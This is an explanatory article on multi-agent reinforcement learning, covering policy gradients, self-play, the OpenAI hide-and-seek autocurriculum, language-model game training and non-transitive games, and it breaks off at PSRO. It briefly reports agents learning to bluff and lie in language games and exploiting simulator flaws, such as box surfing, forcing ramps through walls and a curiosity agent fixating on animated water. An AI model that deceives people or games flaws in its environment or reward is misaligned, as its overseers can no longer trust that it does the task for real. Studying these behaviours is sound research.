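# Strategy, communication and deception in agents trained by multi-agent reinforcement learning

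## Learning in games with other learners

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment, where each program's actions affect what the others experience. The environment is usually a game, such as backgammon, Go, a simulated playground, poker, or more recently a conversation game like Werewolf, in which players with secret roles accuse one another and vote. The programs receive a score rather than instruction in how to play well, and training makes whatever raised the score more frequent. Programs trained this way have developed teamwork, signalling codes, bluffs and, in games played in language, lies. Researchers disagree about how to describe these results and about whether competition between programs can produce abilities that are useful outside the game.

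### Reinforcement learning with a single agent

In this field, an agent is a program that learns from the outcomes of its actions. At each time step, it receives an observation, picks an action and gets back a number called the reward. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one game, often with later rewards scaled down slightly. The policy is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights and written θ. The aim is to find weights that maximize the expected return, J(θ).

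One family of methods does this directly, by estimating which small change in the weights would raise the expected return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, derives the basic version, an algorithm called REINFORCE. In slightly simplified notation the policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\,(R - b)\Big]$$

Here π(a|o) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in which to move the weights to make that action more likely. R is the return, and the baseline b is a reference level, typically the average return so far. After playing, the agent compares its return with the baseline and shifts its weights to make the actions it took more likely if the return was higher and less likely if it was lower.

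A small example shows how little information this update uses. Suppose a policy gives two moves a probability of 0.5 each, picks the first, and wins (return 1, baseline 0). With a learning rate of 0.1, one update raises the probability of the first move to about 0.525. The update doesn't depend on how the move contributed to the win, or whether it did at all. In a game of fifty moves, the same return reinforces all fifty, including the blunders. The learner has to work out which earlier choices led to a reward that arrives only at the end. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) calls this the temporal credit assignment problem. Over enough games, the blunders turn up more often in losses and the errors average out, but this can take a very large number of games. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update.

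### Three kinds of game

With a second agent, the reward depends on what both agents do. In the smallest games, both players move once, at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. The three tables below come from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). Where a cell holds two numbers, the row player's payoff comes first.

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The row player wins if the coins match, and the column player wins if they differ.

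| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In a fully cooperative game all players receive the same reward, so one number per cell is enough.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| **B** | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The prisoner's dilemma is a mixed-motive game. The players' interests partly agree (both would rather have 3 each than 1 each) and partly conflict.

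| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

These games can differ by a single line of code, which determines the reward each agent receives. Garrido-Merchán thinks this is the most important choice in specifying an environment.

What counts as playing well also changes once there are several players, because the best policy for one depends on the policies of the rest. The standard answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player gains by changing its own policy alone. If u_i is player i's expected payoff and π* is the proposed set of policies, then for every player i and every alternative policy π_i

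$$u_i(\pi_i^*, \pi_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*)$$

where −i stands for everybody except i. The tables show how much and how little this promises. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting pays more whatever the other player does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. The cooperative game has three equilibria in fixed moves, worth 10, 6 and 4: a team can settle on the worst of these and neither member can improve matters alone. In matching pennies no pair of fixed moves is stable, since one of the players always gains by switching. The only equilibrium there is for both to choose at random, half and half, which means that an agent unable to randomise cannot represent the solution at all.

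A Markov game models play that lasts more than one move. It consists of a set of players, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and everyone's actions, and a reward function for each player. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and actions. In a partially observed Markov game, each player sees only its own observation of the state, so a sensible policy has to use the history of what that player has seen and done.

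A lone agent facing hidden facts can in principle keep a running estimate of them and act on it. With two agents, Garrido-Merchán explains, that estimate is no longer enough, because each agent also needs to predict the other, which acts on a history the first has never seen. Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck, is an example. Each of two players puts in one chip and gets one private card (jack, queen or king). They may then check or bet one more chip. A player who faces a bet calls or folds, and if nobody folds, the higher card takes the pot. A bet can also affect what the opponent believes, by revealing something about the bettor's card or giving a false impression of it.

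### Why other learners make the problem harder

If the other players' policies stay fixed, an agent can treat them as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán states the exact result that against fixed opponents a Markov game reduces to an ordinary single-agent problem, and solving that problem gives the best response to those opponents. In most multi-agent training, however, the others are learning as well. In matching pennies, heads is worth 0.4 per round to the row player when the column player shows heads 70% of the time, but −0.4 once the column player has learned to show heads only 30% of the time. What the row player learned earlier is now wrong, even though the rules have not changed. This is called non-stationarity, and it removes the guarantee that standard single-agent methods will settle on a good policy.

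It does harm even when the agents are not opponents. Suppose that, in the cooperative table above, an agent's partner is still trying its three moves at random. Move A, which belongs to the best outcome, then earns an average of (10 − 20 + 0)/3, or about −3.3. B averages about −4.7 and C about 1.3. A learner that follows these averages picks C, and so does its partner. By Garrido-Merchán's account, the pair converges on a payoff of 4, whereas a single controller choosing both moves would get 10 straight away.

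Shared rewards also make credit assignment harder, because credit must be assigned across agents as well as across time. When a team of five wins, each member receives the same reward, including any whose actions didn't help, and the policy gradient makes those unhelpful actions a little more likely. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) traces the problem mathematically to the variance of the policy gradient. For each agent, the rewards caused by its teammates' actions are noise, and with more noise it needs more games to learn the same amount. A common partial remedy is to let the training algorithm use all agents' observations and actions when it estimates how good an action was, while each policy still acts only on what its own agent can observe. Murphy calls this centralised training with decentralised execution.

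### Self-play

An agent learning a competitive game needs opponents. Human experts are scarce and slow, and a fixed program is no longer useful for training once the agent can beat it. In self-play, the agent plays against current or past copies of itself. This is easy to implement for a symmetric game. In Murphy's chess example, the same policy plays both sides, and the program swaps the two sets of pieces in the input when it is the other side's turn. The supply of games is limited only by computing power, and the opponent improves as the learner does, so training keeps producing harder tasks (an autocurriculum).

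TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro built at the start of the 1990s, was an early demonstration of learning through self-play. Its network estimated the expected outcome of a position, and the program chose the legal move that led to the position with the best estimate. After each move, training adjusted the network to bring its previous estimates closer to the newest one, and at the end of the game to the actual result, rather than using the policy gradient. The network began with random weights and played both sides. Early games could last several hundred or even several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games, but within a few thousand games it was hitting exposed pieces and playing safe. After 200,000 games, with only the raw board as input, it roughly matched Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games and used hand-made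 features.

Later versions did even better. In 1991 version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point, and Robertie thought a few of its novel strategies improved on how top humans usually played. These stronger versions also received Neurogammon's hand-made features as input, so they reached near-champion level with some human knowledge built in.

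It is also unclear how much Tesauro's learning rule contributed to his program's success. Pollack and Blair, in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, did not use the rule. They started with a network whose weights were all zero, had it play a slightly altered copy of itself, and shifted its weights toward the copy's when the copy won. This crude procedure also produced a competitive player, which suggests that self-play and the nature of backgammon accounted for a good part of Tesauro's result.

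AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in 2017, was much stronger evidence. It started with random weights and learned Go from the rules alone, without human games. During self-play, a search guided by the network looked ahead from each position and usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network to predict the search's choices and the game's result. The finished program won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, extended the approach to chess, and *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists further successes in poker and video games.

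Self-play is easier to rely on in backgammon, Go and chess, which have two players, strictly opposed interests and no hidden information (both sides see backgammon's dice). Murphy notes that self-play in such games provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, at least in theory. The guarantee no longer holds when a game has hidden cards or partly shared interests. An agent may then cycle through strategies without settling, or learn a policy that beats copies of itself but loses to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Most games with room for communication or deception lack the guarantee.

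### Language models as policies

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It already has the form of a policy, since it takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token. To train it on a game, the game has to be put into words. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does this with tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. At each turn, the model receives a description of the position and its role, then writes out some reasoning followed by a move. A program extracts the move and updates the game. The only reward comes at the end, when the winner gets 1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. One model plays both sides. The update is the policy gradient given above, applied to everything the model wrote, so a win makes both the reasoning and the move more likely.

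The same network plays both sides, so a win for one side is a loss for the other, and some roles have an advantage, such as going first in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore use a separate baseline for each game and role, subtracting the running average of the return for that role. If the first player averages 0.4, a draw, which returns 0, counts as −0.4 for the first player but as a positive result for the second. Without the separate baselines, the models gradually stopped reasoning, and after about 200 training steps they were leaving their reasoning sections empty and going straight to a move.

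*Breaking the Impasse* (2026) treats conversational games as two-player zero-sum Markov games in which each player sees the conversation so far plus its own private information, and each action is a free-form utterance. The mathematics hardly changes, but there are far more possible actions. Tesauro counted about 20 legal moves for a typical dice roll in backgammon, whereas the number of possible sentences is practically unlimited. *SPADE* (2026) lists this open-endedness and the sparseness of the reward among the reasons self-play is harder in language.

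A network with random weights would learn next to nothing from wins and losses here, because it would produce unrelated tokens and hardly ever a legal move. Researchers therefore start from a model pretrained to predict an enormous amount of human text. Liu and colleagues used models with four and eight billion weights from the Qwen and Llama families, among others, and trained them for 400 steps of 128 samples each. The total, about 51,000 samples, is roughly a quarter of the number of games that TD-Gammon needed on the raw board. The comparison is loose because the games were far simpler than backgammon, but the pretrained models also had much less left to learn.

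Some training schemes deliberately keep the model close to this starting point. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) trains a model on tasks it sets itself, with a penalty that grows as its outputs become less probable under a fixed reference model. The penalty discourages the model from drifting into text that scores well but no longer resembles ordinary language. An agent that starts from random weights has no language to stay close to, so any code it develops with its partners may be unrecognisable to humans.

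The starting point also affects what an experiment can prove. When TD-Gammon, given only the raw board, learned to hit exposed pieces, the habit can only have come from playing, because the network started with no knowledge of the game. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about poker, negotiation and lying, probably a lot of it. If it bluffs after self-play, it may have bluffed before, or self-play may have made an existing habit more frequent. Before calling the bluffing emergent, one would want to know how the same model behaved before self-play. Liu and colleagues compare their models with the original models before game training, and with copies that only imitated 25,000 expert games, which helps separate the effect of competition from the effect of exposure to the games.

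## How competition creates new tasks

Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, introduced the term autocurriculum for the changing tasks that self-play produces. They were responding to a practical difficulty they call the "problem problem". An agent that has mastered a fixed environment has nothing more to learn there, so researchers have to keep building new environments, which is slow. They illustrate this with one-player Go. On an empty 19-by-19 board, the best way to surround territory with black stones is to line the edge with them, and a learner that discovers this has nothing left to learn. Adding a second player who places white stones turns the task into a game that people have studied for thousands of years.

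### Where the new tasks come from

Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in the value of a policy compared with other policies, and a curriculum as a sequence of challenges. A researcher can design the sequence, for instance by giving agents small mazes before large ones. In an autocurriculum, the learners generate the sequence themselves, because whenever one changes its play, the best reply to it changes too.

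The policy gradient shows how this can lead to new behaviour. Take a seeker in a game of hide-and-seek, with invented numbers. Chasing earns it 0.6 per game on average, so the baseline is about 0.6. Now and then it wastes time pushing a ramp around and earns only 0.1. That is 0.5 below the baseline, so training makes ramp-pushing rarer. Then the hiders learn to wall themselves in. Chasing now earns −0.9, and the baseline sinks to that level. If the seeker happens to push a ramp against the wall, climbs over and earns 0.2, its return is 1.1 above the baseline, and training makes ramp-pushing more frequent. The reward function and the physics are the same as before, and only the hiders have changed. (The seeker must still touch a ramp occasionally for this to work, which is probably one reason such training takes so many games.)

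Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". The agent reaches new situations because its old behaviour no longer earns reward, and it never has to set aside moves for experimenting.

Intrinsic motivation is another way to get an agent to explore without designing a series of tasks. The agent earns a reward for novelty itself, such as reaching a state it has seldom visited. However, it can find an easy source of novelty and stop exploring. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a programmer who rewarded an agent in the video game Pokémon Red for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. The agent left its starting room, reached a spot with animated water, flowers and people walking about, and stayed there because the animation kept producing new screens. Raising the threshold for what counted as new solved the problem. In a competitive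 game, an agent earns nothing for seeing new screens unless doing so helps it win.

An autocurriculum does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, learners can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever, even though each new move beats the previous one.

### Evolved creatures and simulated wrestlers

In 1994 Karl Sims made virtual creatures compete for a cube in a simulated physical world. He used artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. A program randomly varied both the creatures' bodies, made of rigid blocks, and the networks that controlled them. The top-scoring fifth of the population survived and reproduced. Some creatures pushed their rival away from the cube, while others covered the cube with their bodies. In some runs the lead switched many times as each side evolved counters to the other's strategies, and in others one side took the lead early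 and kept it.

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did something similar with policy gradients and fixed bodies, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The agents competed in contests that included sumo wrestling and a penalty shootout, with 1,000 points for winning and −1,000 for losing. The humanoid wrestlers learned a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. The reward depended only on the result of the bout, so the wrestlers developed their techniques by having to beat each other.

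They didn't learn everything that way, however. A humanoid with random weights falls over, and two of them flailing on the ground hardly ever produce a win to learn from. Bansal and colleagues therefore began with a hand-made reward for basics such as staying upright and faded it out:

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

Here s is the hand-made reward at each step, R is the result of the contest, which arrives only at the final step T, and α falls from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training. The hand-made reward taught the agents to stand, and competition then produced the fighting skills. Agents that kept the hand-made reward throughout training did worse. In sumo they only stood up and moved towards the centre of the ring, and they lost to agents whose hand-made reward had faded.

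Bansal and colleagues also tested an agent trained in sumo wrestling on a task without an opponent, staying on its feet in a simulated wind. In the weakest wind it lasted an average of 372 steps out of a possible 500, while an agent trained alone to walk lasted 179. In the strongest wind, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler's skill transferred, but to a task similar to its training. Sumo, unlike walking, trains an agent to withstand shoves, so one would expect the wrestler to do better.

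### The rules of hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), written mostly by researchers at OpenAI, describes a hide-and-seek experiment in which agents can use objects. It is still the standard example of an autocurriculum. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an area with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Instead of an image, each agent receives the position, velocity and size of anything that is in its line of sight and inside a 135-degree cone in front of it.

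An episode lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. In each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider receives a reward of 1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. Every seeker receives the opposite. A hider that builds a perfect shelter therefore gains nothing if a teammate is standing outside. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far from the play area, but no part of the reward concerns boxes, ramps or locks.

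All the agents share one policy network, but each acts on its own observations and memory. Agents with separate networks went through the same phases but needed more games. The policy is trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in a single update. The baseline comes from a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic receives the full state of the game, including what the walls hide from the agents. Because the agents act without the critic, this setup is called centralised training with decentralised execution.

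### Six phases

Baker and colleagues observed six phases of strategy and counter-strategy. The episode counts below are approximate running totals.

| Phase | New behaviour | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From early on |
| 2. Fort building | Hiders move boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside | 25 million |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
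| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them before building | 110 million |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers use a locked ramp to get on top of a box and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

Each phase makes sense only after the one before. Seekers have no use for a ramp until there is a fort to get into, and locking the ramps gains hiders nothing until seekers use them. The hiders needed about 10 million episodes to learn to counter the ramps, while the seekers needed about 270 million to get around the locked ones. Baker and colleagues had assumed that ramp defence would be the last phase.

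Box surfing is possible because the simulator's movement action applies a force to the agent's own body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. An agent standing on a box and gripping it can therefore push itself along, and the box comes with it.

The hiders also learned to divide the work, often fetching separate boxes for the same fort. When defending against surfing, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These gains are well short of double or triple, but they matter because the preparation phase is short. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they discovered surf defence, probably because one or two hiders often couldn't lock everything in time. The reward curve therefore doesn't reliably show what the agents have learned, so Baker and colleagues tracked the phases by measuring how far objects moved and how many of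 them the agents locked.

### What the sequence depends on

Whether competition creates new tasks depends partly on scale. The standard model is small by current standards, with 1.6 million weights, but it took 132 million episodes and 34 hours of large-scale computing to reach ramp defence. Each update used a batch of 64,000 short fragments of play. With batches of 32,000, the agents needed only slightly more episodes, but training took longer. With 16,000 or 8,000, they never reached ramp defence in the episodes allotted.

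The critic's full view of the game also mattered. When Baker and colleagues restricted the critic to what the agent could see, the agents learned to use ramps but did not learn to defend against them with the same amount of compute. This is probably because the restricted view often doesn't show whether a ramp is locked in a far corner or being moved to the fort, so the critic gives the hiders little credit for locking it.

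Baker and colleagues also varied how much the game changed from one episode to the next.

| Hiders and seekers per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
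| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

"Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula" concludes that randomness helps new strategies emerge in its hide-and-seek game. Its table supports a narrower conclusion, that walls matter, because all six phases appeared only in the settings with walls, and in every one of them. Removing the walls makes the game less varied, but it also removes something the agents can build against. In two of the four settings without walls, the hiders ran, carrying a box as a shield. A simpler version of the game also suggests that walls matter. It had a single room with fixed walls, and only the doors changed position between episodes, yet the agents still went through the first four phases. The hiders could not lock ramps in this version, so they pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors. The strategies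 agents develop seem to depend heavily on what the designers put in the room.

### Competition compared with curiosity

Baker and colleagues tested whether agents would learn to use the boxes without an opponent, through intrinsic motivation alone. In their main comparison, an agent earned 0.1/√N for being in a state, where N is the number of times it had been there. An agent earns 0.1 for its first visit to a state and 0.01 for its hundredth, so it does best by moving to states it has visited less often.

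The result depended on what counted as a state. When the state included only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around and shifted boxes a great deal. When Baker and colleagues added the boxes' rotation and velocity, or used everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, the boxes moved much less. With so many quantities in the state, almost any small movement produces one the agent has not seen before, so it has little reason to move a box across the room. Random network distillation, a method meant for such detailed states, did only slightly better. It rewards the agent when one network fails to predict the output of another, fixed network, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states.

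OpenAI concluded in its announcement that competition would be the more scalable way to produce human-relevant skills as environments grow. The experiment does show that this kind of curiosity needs someone to choose the interesting quantities by hand. But the designers of hide-and-seek also guided the agents, by supplying ramps of a useful height, boxes that lock, and a head start for the hiders. They report that some seemingly minor choices, such as whether locks belong to a team or to an individual agent, could greatly increase the training needed. The comparison also rests on how far objects moved and how the behaviour looked to the researchers, neither of which measures ability.

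### Five transfer tests

To get a better measure, Baker and colleagues designed five single-agent tasks in the same simulated world. They compared agents pretrained in hide-and-seek with agents pretrained by curiosity and with agents starting from random weights. They trained all the agents further on each of four tasks. For the fifth, a counting task, they froze the policy and trained only a small added network to read the answer from the agent's memory.

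| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls to the left or right, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both |
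| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as random weights, reached slightly later |

The three wins out of five are only modestly encouraging, because the margins were small and most of the results come from three training runs. The failure on shelter construction is the most informative result, since these agents had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes and could place boxes precisely in hide-and-seek. When they had to protect a cylinder instead of themselves, they learned no faster than a network with no prior training with boxes.

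Baker and colleagues then repeated the tests with agents taken from each of the six phases. On lock and return, agents improved steadily from phase to phase, and those from phase 6 did 20% better than those from phase 1. Navigation and memory evidently improved over the autocurriculum. Counting was best in phase 1 and then got worse. On the two building tasks, agents from phase 1, which had not yet learned to use any tools, did about as well as later agents. Skill at building forts therefore probably wasn't what helped with the blueprint task.

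Baker and colleagues conjecture that the network stores its skills in an entangled form. On this account, further training can reuse general features, such as a way of representing where things are, but cannot separate out the skill of building a wall and apply it to a new purpose. Researchers have since reported larger transfer from games in language models, though those models start with far more general knowledge.

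### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

In October 2026, Chi, Miao and colleagues returned to hide-and-seek in *AgentGarten*, using agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. One hider prepares the scene, and then one seeker takes its turn. Each agent sees only first-person images, which a neural network generates from the simulator's geometry, and acts by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, the hider and seeker each review their own programs and images and write lessons in a "playbook" of short notes, which the agents read in later rounds. The agents improve through these notes, without the policy-gradient updates that the 2019 agents depended on.

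Both playbooks were empty at the start. By round 4 the hiders were moving panels to build a shelter, and by round 10 the seekers were carrying a ramp to a wall and climbing over. In one game a seeker's first jump fell short, and it moved the ramp closer and tried again. Shelters appeared before ramps, as they did in 2019.

At five games a round, shelters took at most 20 games to appear, compared with about 25 million episodes in the original study. That is a ratio of more than a million to one. Chi and colleagues reject this kind of direct comparison, although their own abstract contrasts 4 rounds with "millions" and presents the difference as a gain in learning efficiency. They point out that the 2019 agents began with random weights and had to discover how objects behave, while a pretrained model already has abstract knowledge of tools and geometry. It had to learn how to apply that knowledge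 through a camera and a set of movement commands. The new agents also had to work from images, which is harder than receiving exact positions, as the 2019 agents did.

The comparison calls for further caution because the 2019 figures describe when a strategy became established across a very large number of games, while the 2026 milestones come from a single recorded run in which a behaviour may have appeared only a few times. The 2019 experiment was also widely publicised, so GPT-6 Astra's training data very likely included descriptions of agents building forts and using ramps in this game.

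The opponent's contribution is also unclear. Chi and colleagues used the same playbook method in four other worlds, none of them competitive, and scores rose there too. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth. Two dogs herding sheep went from 60 points to 88. These numbers are noisy because each round had only one episode, but they suggest that a pretrained agent can improve by reviewing its mistakes even without an opponent.

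### What counts as emergent

Emergent behaviour can be defined as behaviour that training produces even though the reward does not specify it and the designers did not program it. Fort building in the 2019 experiment clearly fits this definition, because the reward depended only on who could see whom, nobody programmed the agents to build forts, and the networks started from random weights.

Box surfing is a harder case because it exploits a quirk of the simulator. Dharna and colleagues list it among cases in which agents exploit weaknesses in their environment, and the project produced others. In an early version of the game, the play area had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. In response, the researchers enclosed the area and added the penalty for leaving it. Hiders also learned to get rid of a ramp by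 pushing it into a corner at an angle that forced it through the outer wall.

Box surfing is emergent even though it relies on a rule the designers wrote, which lets an agent push itself along in mid-air. Every behaviour in a simulator relies on something in its code, including climbing a ramp. Surfing differs only in that the designers didn't intend it, and the definition of emergence does not depend on their intentions.

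Emergent behavior also doesn't have to be surprising, although people often use the word that way. Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had predicted the chasing and the forts, which still count as emergent, but not the surfing. OpenAI wrote that it "did not know our environment supported" some of the strategies. Agents can also surprise researchers without exploiting a flaw in the physics. In a variant where the hiders had to protect food, Baker and colleagues expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and box them in.

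The quirk matters when judging how much of what the agents learned would be useful elsewhere, because surfing would not work with a real box. Two of the six phases, surfing and the defence against it, exist only because of how the simulator applies force. Without them, the sequence would have ended where the researchers first expected. The researchers acknowledge that the game allows a limited range of strategies and that agents would probably not go beyond the six phases. The experiment is good evidence that competition can produce several rounds of new tasks, but whether it can do so indefinitely is part of the wider argument about arms races and general capability.

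It is doubtful that GPT-6 Astra meets the part of the definition that requires training to have produced the behaviour. Chi and colleagues call the shelters and ramp crossings emergent, and the agents' task was indeed only to hide or to seek. But the idea of using a ramp to get over a wall came from the model's pretraining, before the first game. Practice can at most have taught it how to do so in this world, for instance how close to the wall the ramp has to stand. The term "emergent" may fit that smaller accomplishment.

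An experiment could test whether the model learned to use ramps through practice or could do so from the start. One group of agents would play ten rounds with their accumulated playbooks, and another would play the same layouts with an empty playbook each round. If the second group used ramps just as often, the model already had the ability and first used it in round 10 by chance. If only the first group used ramps, practice made the difference. A third group, with playbooks but an unchanging opponent, would show whether competition played a part.

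## When winning against oneself does not mean playing well

An agent's wins against recent copies of itself are only weak evidence of how it would do against other opponents. Rock-paper-scissors, where strategies cycle endlessly, is the extreme case, and researchers disagree about how far the problem extends to games like Go and StarCraft.

### Strength, cycles and exploitability

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe a game by a function φ(v, w), which is positive when agent v tends to beat agent w. The game is transitive if each agent has a single strength, f, that settles all its results:

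$$\phi(v, w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In a transitive game, an agent that beats the second-best player also beats the worst. The Elo ratings used in chess rest on nearly the same assumption. They convert a difference in strength into a probability of winning, so a player 200 points ahead should score about 76%.

Self-play relies on the assumption that a version that beats its predecessor also beats all the earlier ones. This can fail in non-transitive games, which contain cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-player zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, each agent's results average out to zero over all possible opponents, so wins against some come with losses to others.

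Exploitability measures a policy's quality without reference to any particular set of opponents. It is the amount that a best-responding opponent can win from the policy beyond the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v^*$$

Here u(π′, π) is the opponent's expected payoff and v* is the value of the game to the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, and a player who picks each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

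A rating can rise without any fall in exploitability. Suppose version 1 of an agent plays rock 60% of the time and the other two moves 20% each. Version 2 favours paper in the same proportions, version 3 favours scissors, version 4 favours rock again, and the cycle continues. Each version scores 58% against the one before, counting draws as half, which corresponds to a gain of about 56 Elo points. If the developers rate each version only by its match with the previous one, version 31 is rated about 1,680 points above version 1, although the two are identical. Against any version, an opponent who knows its favourite move can average 0.4 more wins than losses per game.

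Rating the agent against a large pool of players doesn't solve the problem. In a pool where 60% of players always choose rock, 30% always choose paper and 10% always choose scissors, an agent that chooses each move with equal probability scores 50%. If it switches to always playing paper, it scores 75% and gains about 190 rating points, but its exploitability rises from 0 to 1, the maximum.

### Spiralling away from equilibrium

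Policy gradients can also produce cycles, as matching pennies shows. Let p be the row player's probability of showing heads and q the column player's, and measure both from the equilibrium, with x = p − ½ and y = q − ½. The row player wins when the coins match, so its expected payoff is 4xy, and the column player's is −4xy. If both adjust their probabilities at the same time, with learning rate η, each step is

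$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 4\eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 4\eta x_t$$

Squaring and adding the two gives

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1 + 16\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2)$$

The factor in front is greater than 1 for any learning rate, so the players move further from the equilibrium at every step. If η = 0.05 and the row player starts out showing heads slightly too often, the players take about 32 steps to circle the equilibrium once.

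| Step | Row player's heads | Column player's heads | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The row player is showing too many heads, so the column player shows fewer. The row player, which wants to match, then shifts towards tails as well, and the cycle continues. No step makes either player's result worse against the other's current policy, yet after one full cycle the row player's exploitability has risen from 0.20 to 0.37. During the third cycle, one player starts always showing the same side.

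A smaller learning rate only slows the spiral. With infinitely small steps, the players would circle the equilibrium forever, as *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) notes for this very game. Alternating updates help more. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves, for a game with the same payoff structure, that they keep the players within a bounded distance of the equilibrium. The players never settle on it, but their average policies over time converge to it. Nan, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games*, show that alternating also has an advantage when the strategies must stay within limits, as probabilities do.

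### Training against a population

Since the average can be sound when the latest policy isn't, one remedy is to keep the old policies and train against them. In fictitious play, the learner repeatedly finds a best response to an even mixture of all past policies and adds it to the collection. Starting from rock in rock-paper-scissors, the best response is paper. Against an even mixture of rock and paper, it is paper again, because scissors would lose to the rock still in the mixture. Scissors becomes worthwhile only once paper makes up at least two-thirds of the mixture. The best response changes less and less often, and the mixture converges to a third of each move. This works in any two-player zero-sum game if the best responses are good enough. The guarantee covers only the mixture, so the newest policy may still be very easy to exploit.

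Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, generalised this idea in an algorithm called policy-space response oracles (PSRO):

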